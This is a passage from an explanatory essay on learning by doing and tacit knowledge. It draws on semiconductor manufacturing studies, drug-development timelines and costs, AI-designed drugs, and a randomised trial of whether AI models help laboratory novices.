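The estimates of s averaged about 0.3, so a firm learned roughly three times as much from making a chip itself as from a competitor making one. But competitors make a lot of chips, so a firm that has made 1 million while the others have made 4 million has 2.2 million chips' worth of experience, more than half of it from the others. Firms learned as easily from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many Americans at the time believed they did.

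The average learning rate was 20 percent, the same as Wright's figure for aircraft labour. Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from market prices and each firm's market share, using a standard model of competition. They also could not account for research spending after production began. When they allowed costs to fall with time as well as experience, the average learning rate was still 18 percent, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip dropped from 18 to 1 percent and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19 to 32 percent. The average is therefore much more trustworthy than the rate for any one chip.

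The data also do not show how knowledge passed between firms. Engineers may have changed jobs or swapped information, or one firm may have paid another for its know-how. Irwin and Klenow checked whether partners in joint ventures learned more from each other than from outsiders, but their estimates were too imprecise to show whether they did.

Experience with one generation of chip helped much less with the next generation than with the same one. One study found a sizeable benefit in only two of seven cases. Seven firms that had not made the previous generation entered the market for the 64-kilobit chip, while five experienced firms left. In *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, Gruber (1998) studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off, and found that learning carried over between generations much more widely. He agreed with the other study that firms learned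 mainly from their own production, and that it did not seem to matter much whether the competitors they learned from were domestic or foreign.

The two results may differ because they concern different products. Cumulative output is also a crude measure of what a firm carries forward, since a firm could reuse most of its old process steps in a new chip without having been the largest producer of the old one.

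### Engineers' time

How fast factories learned depended on more than production volume. In statistical work that Appleyard and colleagues summarise, Hatch and Mowery found that a factory could reduce defects faster by assigning more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving. This worked particularly well on defects caused by a step going outside its tolerances, which are more common in new processes. Stray particles cause defects in mature processes too.

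*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a 1998 article by Hatch and Mowery, reports that new processes interrupted learning on existing ones by taking away the engineers working on them. The car plant had the same problem when it introduced a third version of its model and defects on the first version rose.

Factories that began with many defects also struggled to catch up with those that began with few, especially on the most advanced chips. Appleyard and colleagues suggest that know-how takes time to spread through staff changes and technical journals. This is compatible with the large spillovers Irwin and Klenow found, since a leader stays ahead for much of a chip's commercial life even if competitors get its knowledge after a year or two.

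Hatch and Mowery observed firms rather than assigning them methods at random, so well-run firms may have both employed more engineers and made better use of them. They also found that large differences between firms remained after accounting for the practices they could measure.

### Copying a process without fully understanding it

Some of what engineers learn about a process applies only to the facility where they learned it, and is lost when the process moves. Hatch and Mowery found that transfers went better when the firm had a dedicated development facility, put it close to the factory and used the same equipment in both.

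Engineers use identical equipment in different factories because nobody fully understands the process. If they do not know which of 1,000 variables affect yield, they cannot know which differences between two factories are harmless. They can copy everything instead of finding out. Intel calls its version of this method "Copy Exactly!".

Appleyard and colleagues describe how such a policy worked at a chip maker they call by the pseudonym Multiplex Electronics. The firm duplicated equipment, materials, automation and process controls at all its sites, and took about six years to fully implement the policy. It allowed some differences between sites for altitude and temperature. A factory receiving a process could change a step or a recipe only with a waiver, which required compelling data. Requests to change equipment rarely succeeded.

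Copying can transfer knowledge that nobody has recognised. Someone who copied the TEA laser's layout as well as its circuit would have included the short wire without knowing about inductance. But a British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, and it failed. A copy has to match the original in the right details, so chip makers specify a great many of them. A second firm studied under a pseudonym, Supreme Technologies, began matching new equipment purchases down to the model number and setting identical specifications for chemicals, gases and temperatures.

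Multiplex brought production staff to the development site for six months to a year, where they helped to increase output before doing the same at their own factory. The two sites also compiled a large binder of specifications, including a section on how the process tended to fail. Because the firm moved machines, people and documents together, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

Copying makes improvement harder. A local engineer with a good idea has to collect convincing evidence before trying it in production, and that may take many batches when results vary randomly from one batch to the next. The firm accepts slower improvement at each site in return for fewer unexplained failures.

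### Two development projects

Supreme Technologies had studied its earlier transfers and adopted sensible rules, but broke several of them in its next project. About 90 percent of the steps in the new process were new, compared with a more typical 50 to 55 percent. The firm expected to have a basic version running within two years. After eighteen months it had to reorganise the team, keeping only one of the original members, and the process took another year and a half to meet its targets.

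Slow experiments caused part of the delay. The development facility had at most one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to queue. The team also had to send finished chips abroad for packaging before it could test how long they would last, and the packaging plant gave these small lots low priority. More machines and a faster packaging service would have shortened the cycle time.

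Poor planning caused other problems. When the transfer began, the firm had not settled the size of the chip's basic building block, so its engineers had to spend time comparing options, with little input from marketing. Managers had also switched the receiving factory no more than six months before the transfer, and the new one used wafers of a different diameter.

Multiplex limited how much it changed at once. It made each new product first on a process it already knew well, and introduced a substantially new process only for a smaller version of that product. It tried to keep at least 70 percent of the steps from one process to the next. It also developed each process in a facility large enough for early commercial production. This facility produced up to seven times as many wafers a week as Supreme's did when the transfer began. The higher volume revealed problems that a small facility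 would not have revealed, and the engineers who had designed the process were still there to fix them.

This comparison involves only two companies, one developing a memory chip and the other a logic chip. Supreme's project was also much more ambitious, so it would probably have taken longer under any management. Its managers later said they should have begun with a smaller version of an existing product, which would have let them introduce some of the new steps earlier.

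### Engineers against algorithms

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) tested whether computers could develop one step of a chipmaking process more cheaply than engineers. The step was a plasma etch, which uses electrically charged gas to cut a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide. The engineers and computers had to find a recipe, meaning a combination of settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature, that produced a hole of the right shape.

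All the experiments took place in a simulator. A player submitted one or more recipes as a batch and received six measurements of the hole and a picture of it. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch another $1,000 for the use of the equipment. The player with the lowest total cost won. A random recipe had a 0.003 percent chance of meeting the target.

Six engineers with doctorates took part. The three senior engineers needed about half as much money as the three junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. The engineers improved quickly at first, then spent a long time fine-tuning because they had to get all six measurements right at once.

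The computers used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. Three algorithms of this kind each played 100 times, starting with 32 random recipes and then trying one at a time. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. One attempt that the researchers allowed to continue cost $739,000.

The researchers then had the best engineer start the work and an algorithm finish it. The engineer passed on the results so far and a narrower range of settings to search. When the algorithm took over very early, the total cost was usually higher than for the engineer working alone. At the best handover point, the strongest algorithm reached the target for a median of $52,000, including the engineer's spending. Later handovers raised the total cost again, because the engineer's extra experiments cost more than they saved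 once the algorithm took over.

Much of the engineer's contribution was narrowing the search range. With the same budget as the engineer, random guessing would have succeeded less than 0.2 percent of the time in the full range and about 13 percent of the time in the narrower one.

The $52,000 figure probably understates what the combined method would cost in practice. The researchers found the best handover point by trying several, and they acknowledge that a real project would need a way to identify it in advance. But the $105,000 benchmark was the best result among six engineers, so the algorithms were compared with an unusually good result. The cost rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage, because an engineer who submitted four recipes at a time paid $1,250 per recipe, while an algorithm that submitted them one at a time paid $2,000.

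The study measured financial cost rather than time. An algorithm that waits for each result before choosing the next recipe needs more rounds than an engineer who tests four at once, so the cheaper method could take longer in a real laboratory. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers would probably consider one recipe per batch inefficient.

The simulator also left out much of what makes chip development hard. Real wafers and equipment vary, which is why Bohn's plants missed so many improvements. The researchers used a simulator partly to avoid this variation. The task covered only one of hundreds of steps, so it did not test how steps interact. Halving the cost of developing one etch would help, but it would not have solved Supreme's problems with its packaging plant or its choice of factory.

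All the researchers worked for Lam Research, an American company that makes equipment for chip factories. Lam Research's *AI for IC process technology development* (2023) announced that the company was incorporating the lessons into its development work. The announcement does not show how much the method saves on real wafers. In December 2024 the programme of a Materials Research Society meeting, MRS (2024), listed a talk about the study. Its abstract described the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive" but suggested that it could also help to assess the training of engineers.

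The algorithms began with no knowledge of plasma physics, so their poor early results are weak evidence of how AI systems that have learned from textbooks or earlier projects would perform. Kanarik and colleagues suggest building such knowledge into the algorithms so that engineers can hand the work over to them sooner. The researchers still expect that developers will need new experiments close to the target, where the settings interact in complicated ways and older data are less useful.

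## New medicines and the time taken by trials

Drug developers can wait years to find out whether a drug works, whereas chip engineers often wait weeks to find out whether a change has worked. The decisive test of a drug is whether patients get better, and many diseases change slowly. Developers use cell cultures and animals as stand-ins for patients, but most drugs that pass these tests still fail in people.

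### From target to approval

Developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to contribute to a disease. In the nonclinical stage they look for a compound that acts on the target, improve it and test it on cells and animals. In Phase I a few dozen people take the drug, mainly to test its safety. Phase II is the first serious test of whether it works, and Phase III repeats that test in larger groups. A regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then reviews the evidence.

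Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated averages for each stage from data for 2000 to 2018:

| Stage | Months until the next stage starts | Candidates that move on | Cost (2018 dollars) | Patients per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | 31.2 | 68% | $11.8 million | none |
| Phase I | 16.6 | 60% | $7.1 million | 51 |
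| Phase II | 27.2 | 36% | $21.0 million | 235 |
| Phase III | 25.9 | 66% | $89.3 million | 630 |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 88% | $2.6 million | none |

The times add up to 117 months, or just under ten years. About one in eight candidates that enter Phase I is approved. From the nonclinical stage, the approval rate is 8.5 percent overall, 4.1 percent for cancer drugs and 17.8 percent for drugs for blood disorders.

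IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) reports that the clinical part of development took a median of 10 years in 2025, compared with about seven years in the older figures in the table. The two sources use different samples and methods, so this does not show that trials have slowed down by three years. IQVIA's figure fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, then rose to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

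Some of this time has little to do with biology. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. The gap between one trial and the next grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Companies use these gaps to decide whether to continue and to prepare the next trial. IQVIA runs trials for drug companies, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to delays that better management could fix.

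Cost estimates vary even more. Sertkaya and colleagues put the average cost of a successful drug at $173 million, or $516 million including failures and $879 million including both failures and the cost of capital. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* covers 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019 and gives a mean of $1.31 billion but a median of $708 million, because a few very expensive drugs pull up the mean. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* reports $2.67 billion per drug in 2025 for 20 of the largest drug companies. That figure depends on total R&D spending and the number of drugs in late development, so it rises when the number of drugs falls, as happened that year.

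### What instant discovery would save

If AI made the whole nonclinical stage instant, the remaining stages would still take 86 months, so the speed-up by Amdahl's law would be 1.36 times. If the remaining stages take ten years, as in IQVIA's figure for 2025, the speed-up would be only 1.26 times. Sertkaya and colleagues do not count the search for a target as a separate stage. Including it would increase the time saved, but trials and review would still take years.

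Success rates affect spending and the number of new drugs. The average spending per approved drug, including failures, is

Σ cᵢ / Pᵢ

where cᵢ is the cost of stage i and Pᵢ is the chance that a candidate entering that stage eventually wins approval. Applied to the figures in the table, this gives:

| Scenario | Years to approval for a successful drug | Spending per approved drug | Approvals per 100 candidates entering Phase I |
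|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 9.8 | $454 million | 12.5 |
| Nonclinical stage instant and free | 7.2 | $315 million | 12.5 |
| Phase II success rate doubled to 72% | 9.8 | $306 million | 25 |
| Both | 7.2 | $236 million | 25 |

These totals leave out the cost of capital and of studies after approval. Doubling the Phase II success rate saves about as much money as making the nonclinical stage free. It also doubles the number of drugs that come out of a given number of trials, but it doesn't shorten the time it takes to develop a successful drug.

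Instant discovery looks more valuable after counting the cost of capital, because investors wait years for a return on early spending. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the nonclinical stage accounts for 40 percent of the total cost when capital is included. This share is uncertain because they derived nonclinical costs from a ratio in an older study.

It is also optimistic to assume that discovery could be instant, because the nonclinical stage includes making compounds and testing them in animals. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a start-up, Capable, that says it can go from an AI design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To get data that quickly, the company also built its own mouse facility, got its experimental protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

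### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of R&D had "halved roughly every 9 years since 1950" (quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*). They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law backwards. At that rate, the number falls about a hundredfold in sixty years.

The tools of discovery improved greatly over the same period. The number of drug-like molecules each chemist could make rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. Output per dollar still fell enormously. This is some of the best historical evidence on what plentiful ideas can achieve by themselves, although the fall might have been even worse without the new tools.

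In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell thinks the most important cause of the decline may be the success of older drugs. When a drug's patent expires, it becomes much cheaper but works as well as before. These generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 percent. A new drug has to be better than a good, cheap old one, so companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has a poor record. Researchers have also given up some fast methods for good reasons, including ways of trying out drugs on patients in the 1950s and 1960s that would horrify people today.

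The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and the number has roughly doubled since. Scannell calls the improvement in productivity modest compared with the earlier fall. The average new drug also has fewer eligible patients now, partly because companies work more on rare diseases.

The latest figures do not show a strong recovery. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute, but Deloitte's estimate of the cost per drug rose by 20 percent that year. One year's change at 20 companies is not enough to show that Eroom's law has returned.

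### Better tests or more tests

Many drugs still fail, even though companies can make and screen far more molecules than before. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) argues that the predictive validity of the tests matters more than the number of candidates tested.

In their model each candidate has a true quality R and a test score Y. Both follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between them, ρ, measures the test's predictive validity. Developers keep a candidate if its score reaches a threshold y, and it succeeds if its true quality reaches a threshold r. The share of the candidates they keep that will succeed is

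P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Testing more candidates lets developers raise y and keep only the best scorers. But if ρ is close to zero, the best scorers are mostly lucky, so raising y hardly helps. Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, increasing ρ by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates.

In one comparison, a tenth of all candidates are good enough to succeed, and each test passes the top tenth of scores:

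| Tests in a row | Correlation | Candidates screened per success found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |

A perfect test would require ten candidates, since only one in ten is good. The single good test also lets through a smaller share of failures than either series of weaker tests.

Scannell and Bosley explain Eroom's law by a decline in how well the models used to test drugs predict results in humans. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so they led to effective drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies had little reason to keep using the models. The diseases that still needed drugs were those with poor models, and a small drop in average predictive validity could cancel out a huge increase in screening.

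The explanation is plausible but hard to test. Nobody can give hundreds of untested compounds to patients to find out how well a mouse model predicts the outcome, so researchers do not know the historical values of ρ. The mathematical result is better supported, and Scannell and Bosley found broadly similar results with other distributions.

Software that proposes more molecules is therefore much less useful than software that predicts which ones will help patients. An AI system can make such predictions only if its training data resemble the patients. Scannell argues that these data are poor for the diseases that still lack good drugs, and that better data would be expensive and slow to collect.

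### The Covid-19 vaccines

In January 2020 the American company Moderna and government scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within two or three days of the virus's genome being published. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making the virus's spike protein. The body's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the design |
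|---|---|---|
| 13 January | The team settles the vaccine's sequence | 0 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
| 27 July | Phase III begins | 196 |
| 22 October | Moderna finishes enrolling 30,000 volunteers | 283 |
| 16 November | First results on efficacy | 308 |
| 18 December | FDA authorises emergency use | 340 |

Designing the mRNA vaccine for Covid-19 instantly would have shortened its development by less than 1 percent. The design was quick only because of earlier experiments. Researchers had been working on mRNA for decades, and work on the related MERS virus had shown how to hold the spike protein in the right shape.

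Yet testing was much faster than usual. Moderna's vaccine went from its first volunteer to emergency authorisation in nine months. Drugs against infections take an average of 72 months from the start of Phase I to approval, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. Emergency authorisation required less than full approval, but Moderna received full approval in January 2022, less than two years after the first dose.

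The companies saved much of this time by working in parallel. They prepared each phase before the previous one had finished, and Pfizer and BioNTech combined Phases II and III of their vaccine in a single trial. Regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Manufacturers also produced doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, which would normally have been too risky financially. Governments took on much of that risk. In August 2020, for example, the United States agreed to pay Moderna about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses.

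Money also helped Moderna enrol its 30,000 volunteers in under three months, though the pandemic gave people a strong reason to volunteer. A company testing a drug for a rare disease could not expect to enrol that many people so quickly.

Other waits were harder to shorten. Volunteers received their second dose four weeks after the first, and their immune systems needed time to respond. The FDA wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the volunteers. The researchers also had to wait for people to catch the virus. The expected number of cases in the placebo group is roughly

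N · λ · t

where N is the number of people in the group, λ is the rate of infection and t is the time. Doubling the number of volunteers halves the wait for a given number of cases, so here money can buy time. But λ depends on the epidemic, which was growing quickly in the United States that autumn. Moderna's final analysis had 196 cases, 185 of them in the placebo group.

Companies could remove much of the usual delay, but they rarely have enough reason to pay for it. According to figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, a company that started Phase III at the same time as Phase II would save 27 months if the drug worked. But 64 percent of candidates fail to get past Phase II, so the company would waste up to $57 million per candidate on average. If the Phase II success rate doubled, that figure would fall to $25 million. Better predictions of which drugs will work could therefore speed up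 trials by making it cheaper to run the phases in parallel.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures from a public database that opened in 1971. Experimenters had worked out these structures over decades, mostly by firing X-rays at protein crystals. AlphaFold can spare researchers much of this work for a new protein, but DeepMind could not have trained it without the earlier experiments.

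Blekhman quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who described the achievement as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The claim is about finding structures, which is only one part of drug discovery. Knowing a target's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but it does not show whether acting on the target will help a patient.

There is no clear sign yet that AlphaFold has shortened the time to approval. It is too early to expect one, because a drug that completed ten years of clinical development in 2025 entered trials around 2015, before AlphaFold existed. Even in later years, AlphaFold cannot directly save more time than companies now spend on discovery.

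### Drugs designed with AI

The first estimates of how AI-discovered drugs perform in trials came from 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. The 2026 review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that about 90 percent of those that finished Phase I succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. In Phase II about 40 percent succeeded, no better than usual. But 67 of the 75 were still in trials in 2023, so few had produced a final result.

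Researchers disagree about what the Phase I result means. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in the review, argue that most of these drugs used well-known biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems. Companies may have chosen safer projects, which could explain the result even if AI did not make the drugs safer.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, uses newer figures and makes a fairer comparison, between small companies' AI-enabled drugs and other drugs from similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase I, substantially more than the others. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few had reached the end of Phase III to analyse. The sample is small, and the AI companies may have picked easier targets.

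If AI raised the Phase I success rate from 60 to 75 percent and changed nothing else, approvals per 100 candidates entering trials would rise from 12.5 to about 15.6. That gain would be useful, but much smaller than the gain from doubling the success rate in Phase II, where most drugs fail.

Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is further along in testing than any other drug from generative AI. The disease gradually scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Doctors measure the disease by forced vital capacity, the volume of air a patient can breathe out after a deep breath.

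Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that in a trial of 71 patients in China, the group that took 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20.3. This is encouraging, but each dose group was small, 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years, and early signs can disappear. For example, the American company Recursion used AI to pick out an existing compound, REC-994, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, but gave up on it in 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

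Rentosertib's next trial is a better test. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a study in which 320 patients will take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026), and the trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. That is longer than the average nonclinical stage, so even instant discovery would probably have saved less time than this last step will take.

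AI may also save time in running trials and preparing applications. In a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit group for life-science companies, 54 percent of respondents said that teams working on regulatory submissions and reporting were benefiting from AI, according to R&D World. Only 1 percent reported value from it in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living cells. The drug company Merck reported a tenfold gain in efficiency after automating its testing of patient samples from vaccine trials. But faster paperwork and sample testing do not shorten a 52-week course of treatment.

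Deloitte argues in *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* that AI has not yet cut costs or sped up drug development across the industry, and that spending on AI has probably added to the cost per drug. Deloitte advises companies on how to use AI and recommends using it more widely, but the rising costs are consistent with its view that AI has not yet produced savings.

### Replacing animal and early human tests

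Researchers are developing substitutes for animal tests, including organs-on-chips and computer models of patients, often called digital twins. An organ-on-a-chip is a small device in which human cells grow under conditions meant to imitate an organ. The United States removed its legal requirement for animal tests in December 2022, and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase them out for some drugs, starting with antibodies.

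Advocates point to how often drugs fail after passing animal tests. *Need for NAMs* (new approach methodologies), a 2026 review, collects clinical failure rates from 25 publications going back to 1963. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* attributes about 75 percent of development costs to failures. These figures show that many drugs that pass animal tests do not work in people, but not how many dangerous drugs the tests stopped or whether a chip would have done better.

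Replacing animal tests with simulations could directly save only part of the 31-month nonclinical stage, since chemists would still have to find and improve the compound. If a simulation could also replace Phase I entirely, a successful drug would reach approval another 17 months sooner. Replacing Phase I would be hard to justify today, because people first encounter the drug's side effects in that phase.

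More accurate tests could save far more by preventing failures in Phases II and III. Scannell and Bosley's model shows why developers should check a new test against results in people. A chip whose results closely match those from mice may be wrong in the same cases, and adding a second test of this kind can even lower the share of chosen drugs that succeed.

Companies also have a weak incentive to pay for better tests. They can patent a new molecule, but once a new test has led to a drug that works in early trials, competitors can pursue the same biological mechanism without having paid for the test. Scannell concludes that private companies invest too much in new molecules and too little in ways of testing them.

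Public funders could fill some of this gap. Scannell and Bosley propose standard collections of drugs with known effects in people, which laboratories could use to compare their tests. This works best for diseases that already have good treatments. For a disease with no effective drug, researchers can check whether a new test would have rejected the drugs that failed, but not whether it would have accepted one that works.

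## A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran a randomised trial to find out whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Drug developers use the same method to test whether a medicine works.

AI models were already beating experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation where one of the trial's organisers works. The organisers wanted to know whether AI could give untrained people skills they might misuse. Their trial is also one of the few direct tests of how far on-screen advice can replace practice.

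### What the participants did

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

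Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, getting cells to produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

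### Results

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
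| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for keeping cells alive came close. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, where 80 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 63 percent of the others. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The researchers broke the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the final one in assembling DNA.

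With so few people finishing, luck had a large effect on the main result. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, at 7.8 percent. Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). By that second estimate, if 6.6 percent of people succeed at the core sequence without AI, about 9 percent would succeed with it, but the true figure could plausibly be from 4.5 to 15.5 percent. The researchers had not planned this analysis, which is another reason for caution.

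The researchers had designed the trial assuming that 19 percent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but it does little to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

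### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

One explanation for the weak result is that AI could not teach manual skills. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey things like sterile technique and the appearance of healthy cells better than text does. Such knowledge fits Collins's category of what people can show but cannot put into words.

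But the researchers had also expected keeping cells alive to be difficult, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. AI also seemed to help most with this task. For this skill at least, a motivated beginner with videos and unlimited attempts could often learn it without an apprenticeship.

Assembling DNA went much worse, partly for reasons unrelated to manual skill. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see what had gone wrong.

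Many of the AI users who failed at this task had used the wrong materials or method, according to their notebooks. Of the 60 who requested materials, 56 had requested the right ones, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 with an approach that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 12 out of 29, or 41 percent. The original analysis implied a rate of 12 out of 56, or 21 percent, which made the bench work look like the bottleneck.

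If all 60 had used a workable approach and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Of the 29, 17 failed despite a workable plan, so manual skill or other practical problems still held many people back.

The models' mistakes are probably easier to fix than the participants' lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older models were much worse at handling poorly written questions. They expect a new trial could show a larger benefit.

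AI helps novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tests from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about four. The tests also differed from the laboratory tasks in other ways, so the gap between the two results only roughly indicates how much the need for practical work limits AI's help.

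### What the trial leaves open

The trial was itself slow. It took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR proposes running such trials about every six months alongside the faster written tests, which are proxies for what people can do in a laboratory.

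No repeat of the trial with 2026 models seems to be public yet, and neither does any randomised trial of live video guidance or of AI help for trained scientists at the bench. Hong and colleagues write that earlier hands-on studies were rare, and either had ten or fewer participants or were short.

Because the trial studied novices, it cannot show whether trained scientists would benefit more or less from AI help. They might benefit more because they can ask better questions and recognise bad advice, or less because they already know much of what the AI would tell them.

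The trial also cannot show whether AI is a good substitute for a human teacher, because neither group had one. Participants could not email an expert or post a question on a forum, whereas a new member of a real laboratory can ask the person at the next bench. A trial that compared AI with a human mentor would be more useful for estimating how much AI could shorten scientific training.

Better use of AI might have improved the results. For instance, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of an unhealthy culture might have helped the AI identify the problem. But people who used AI more or uploaded more images were not clearly better at keeping cells alive. In other ways the trial was easier than real work, because the researchers had already equipped the laboratory and bought the materials.

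### Ways for AI to acquire skill or pass it on

In 2014 the economist David Autor called the problem that tacit knowledge creates for automation "Polanyi's paradox". A programmer has to tell a conventional computer exactly what to do, but people cannot state the rules behind much of what they do well, such as recognising a face.

Machine learning can get around this problem, because a system can learn a skill from examples even when people can't explain it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, although nobody could have written down everything a strong player knows.

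The machine still needs examples, though. Go players had recorded huge numbers of games, and AlphaGo could easily play many more against itself. But scientists rarely record how they hold a pipette or why they threw away a culture, so for laboratory skills the difficulty shifts from stating the rules to collecting the data.

Video and sensors could supply some of this know-how, including details that nobody knew were important. For example, a film of the TEA laser would have shown the short wire. But a system would need footage of both failed and working lasers, or enough information about physics, to work out that the wire mattered. Recording touch would require other sensors.

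A simpler approach is to write the know-how down for an AI agent, an AI system that can plan and carry out a task using tools. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes "skills", which are sets of instructions, often text files, that tell an agent how to do a task and what to produce. A laboratory can share these files and give its agents access to old notebooks. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at the company, says she has turned parts of her research process into skills.

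Writing skills down could preserve much of the know-how that people could describe but usually don't. They now have more reason to describe it, because an agent can use the instructions immediately. An agent's mistakes also show its user what the instructions left out, which might help capture details that experts don't think to mention. But people cannot write down what they have not noticed. Google DeepMind also gives no figures on how well agents perform with these skills.

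AI could also coach people while they work. Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) imagined assistants they could talk to while their hands were busy, with diagrams on a wall-mounted screen. Some wanted robots to make up for unsteady hands. One said that for things too small to see "you have to train your muscle memory", which suggests that even a good coach would not remove the need for practice. The interviews describe what scientists wanted and did not test a working system.

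Robots could practise for themselves. A robot learning to grow cells would wait as long as a student for each culture to grow. But a laboratory could run many robots at once and copy what one learned to the others, at least if their equipment were similar enough, whereas each person has to learn the skill individually.

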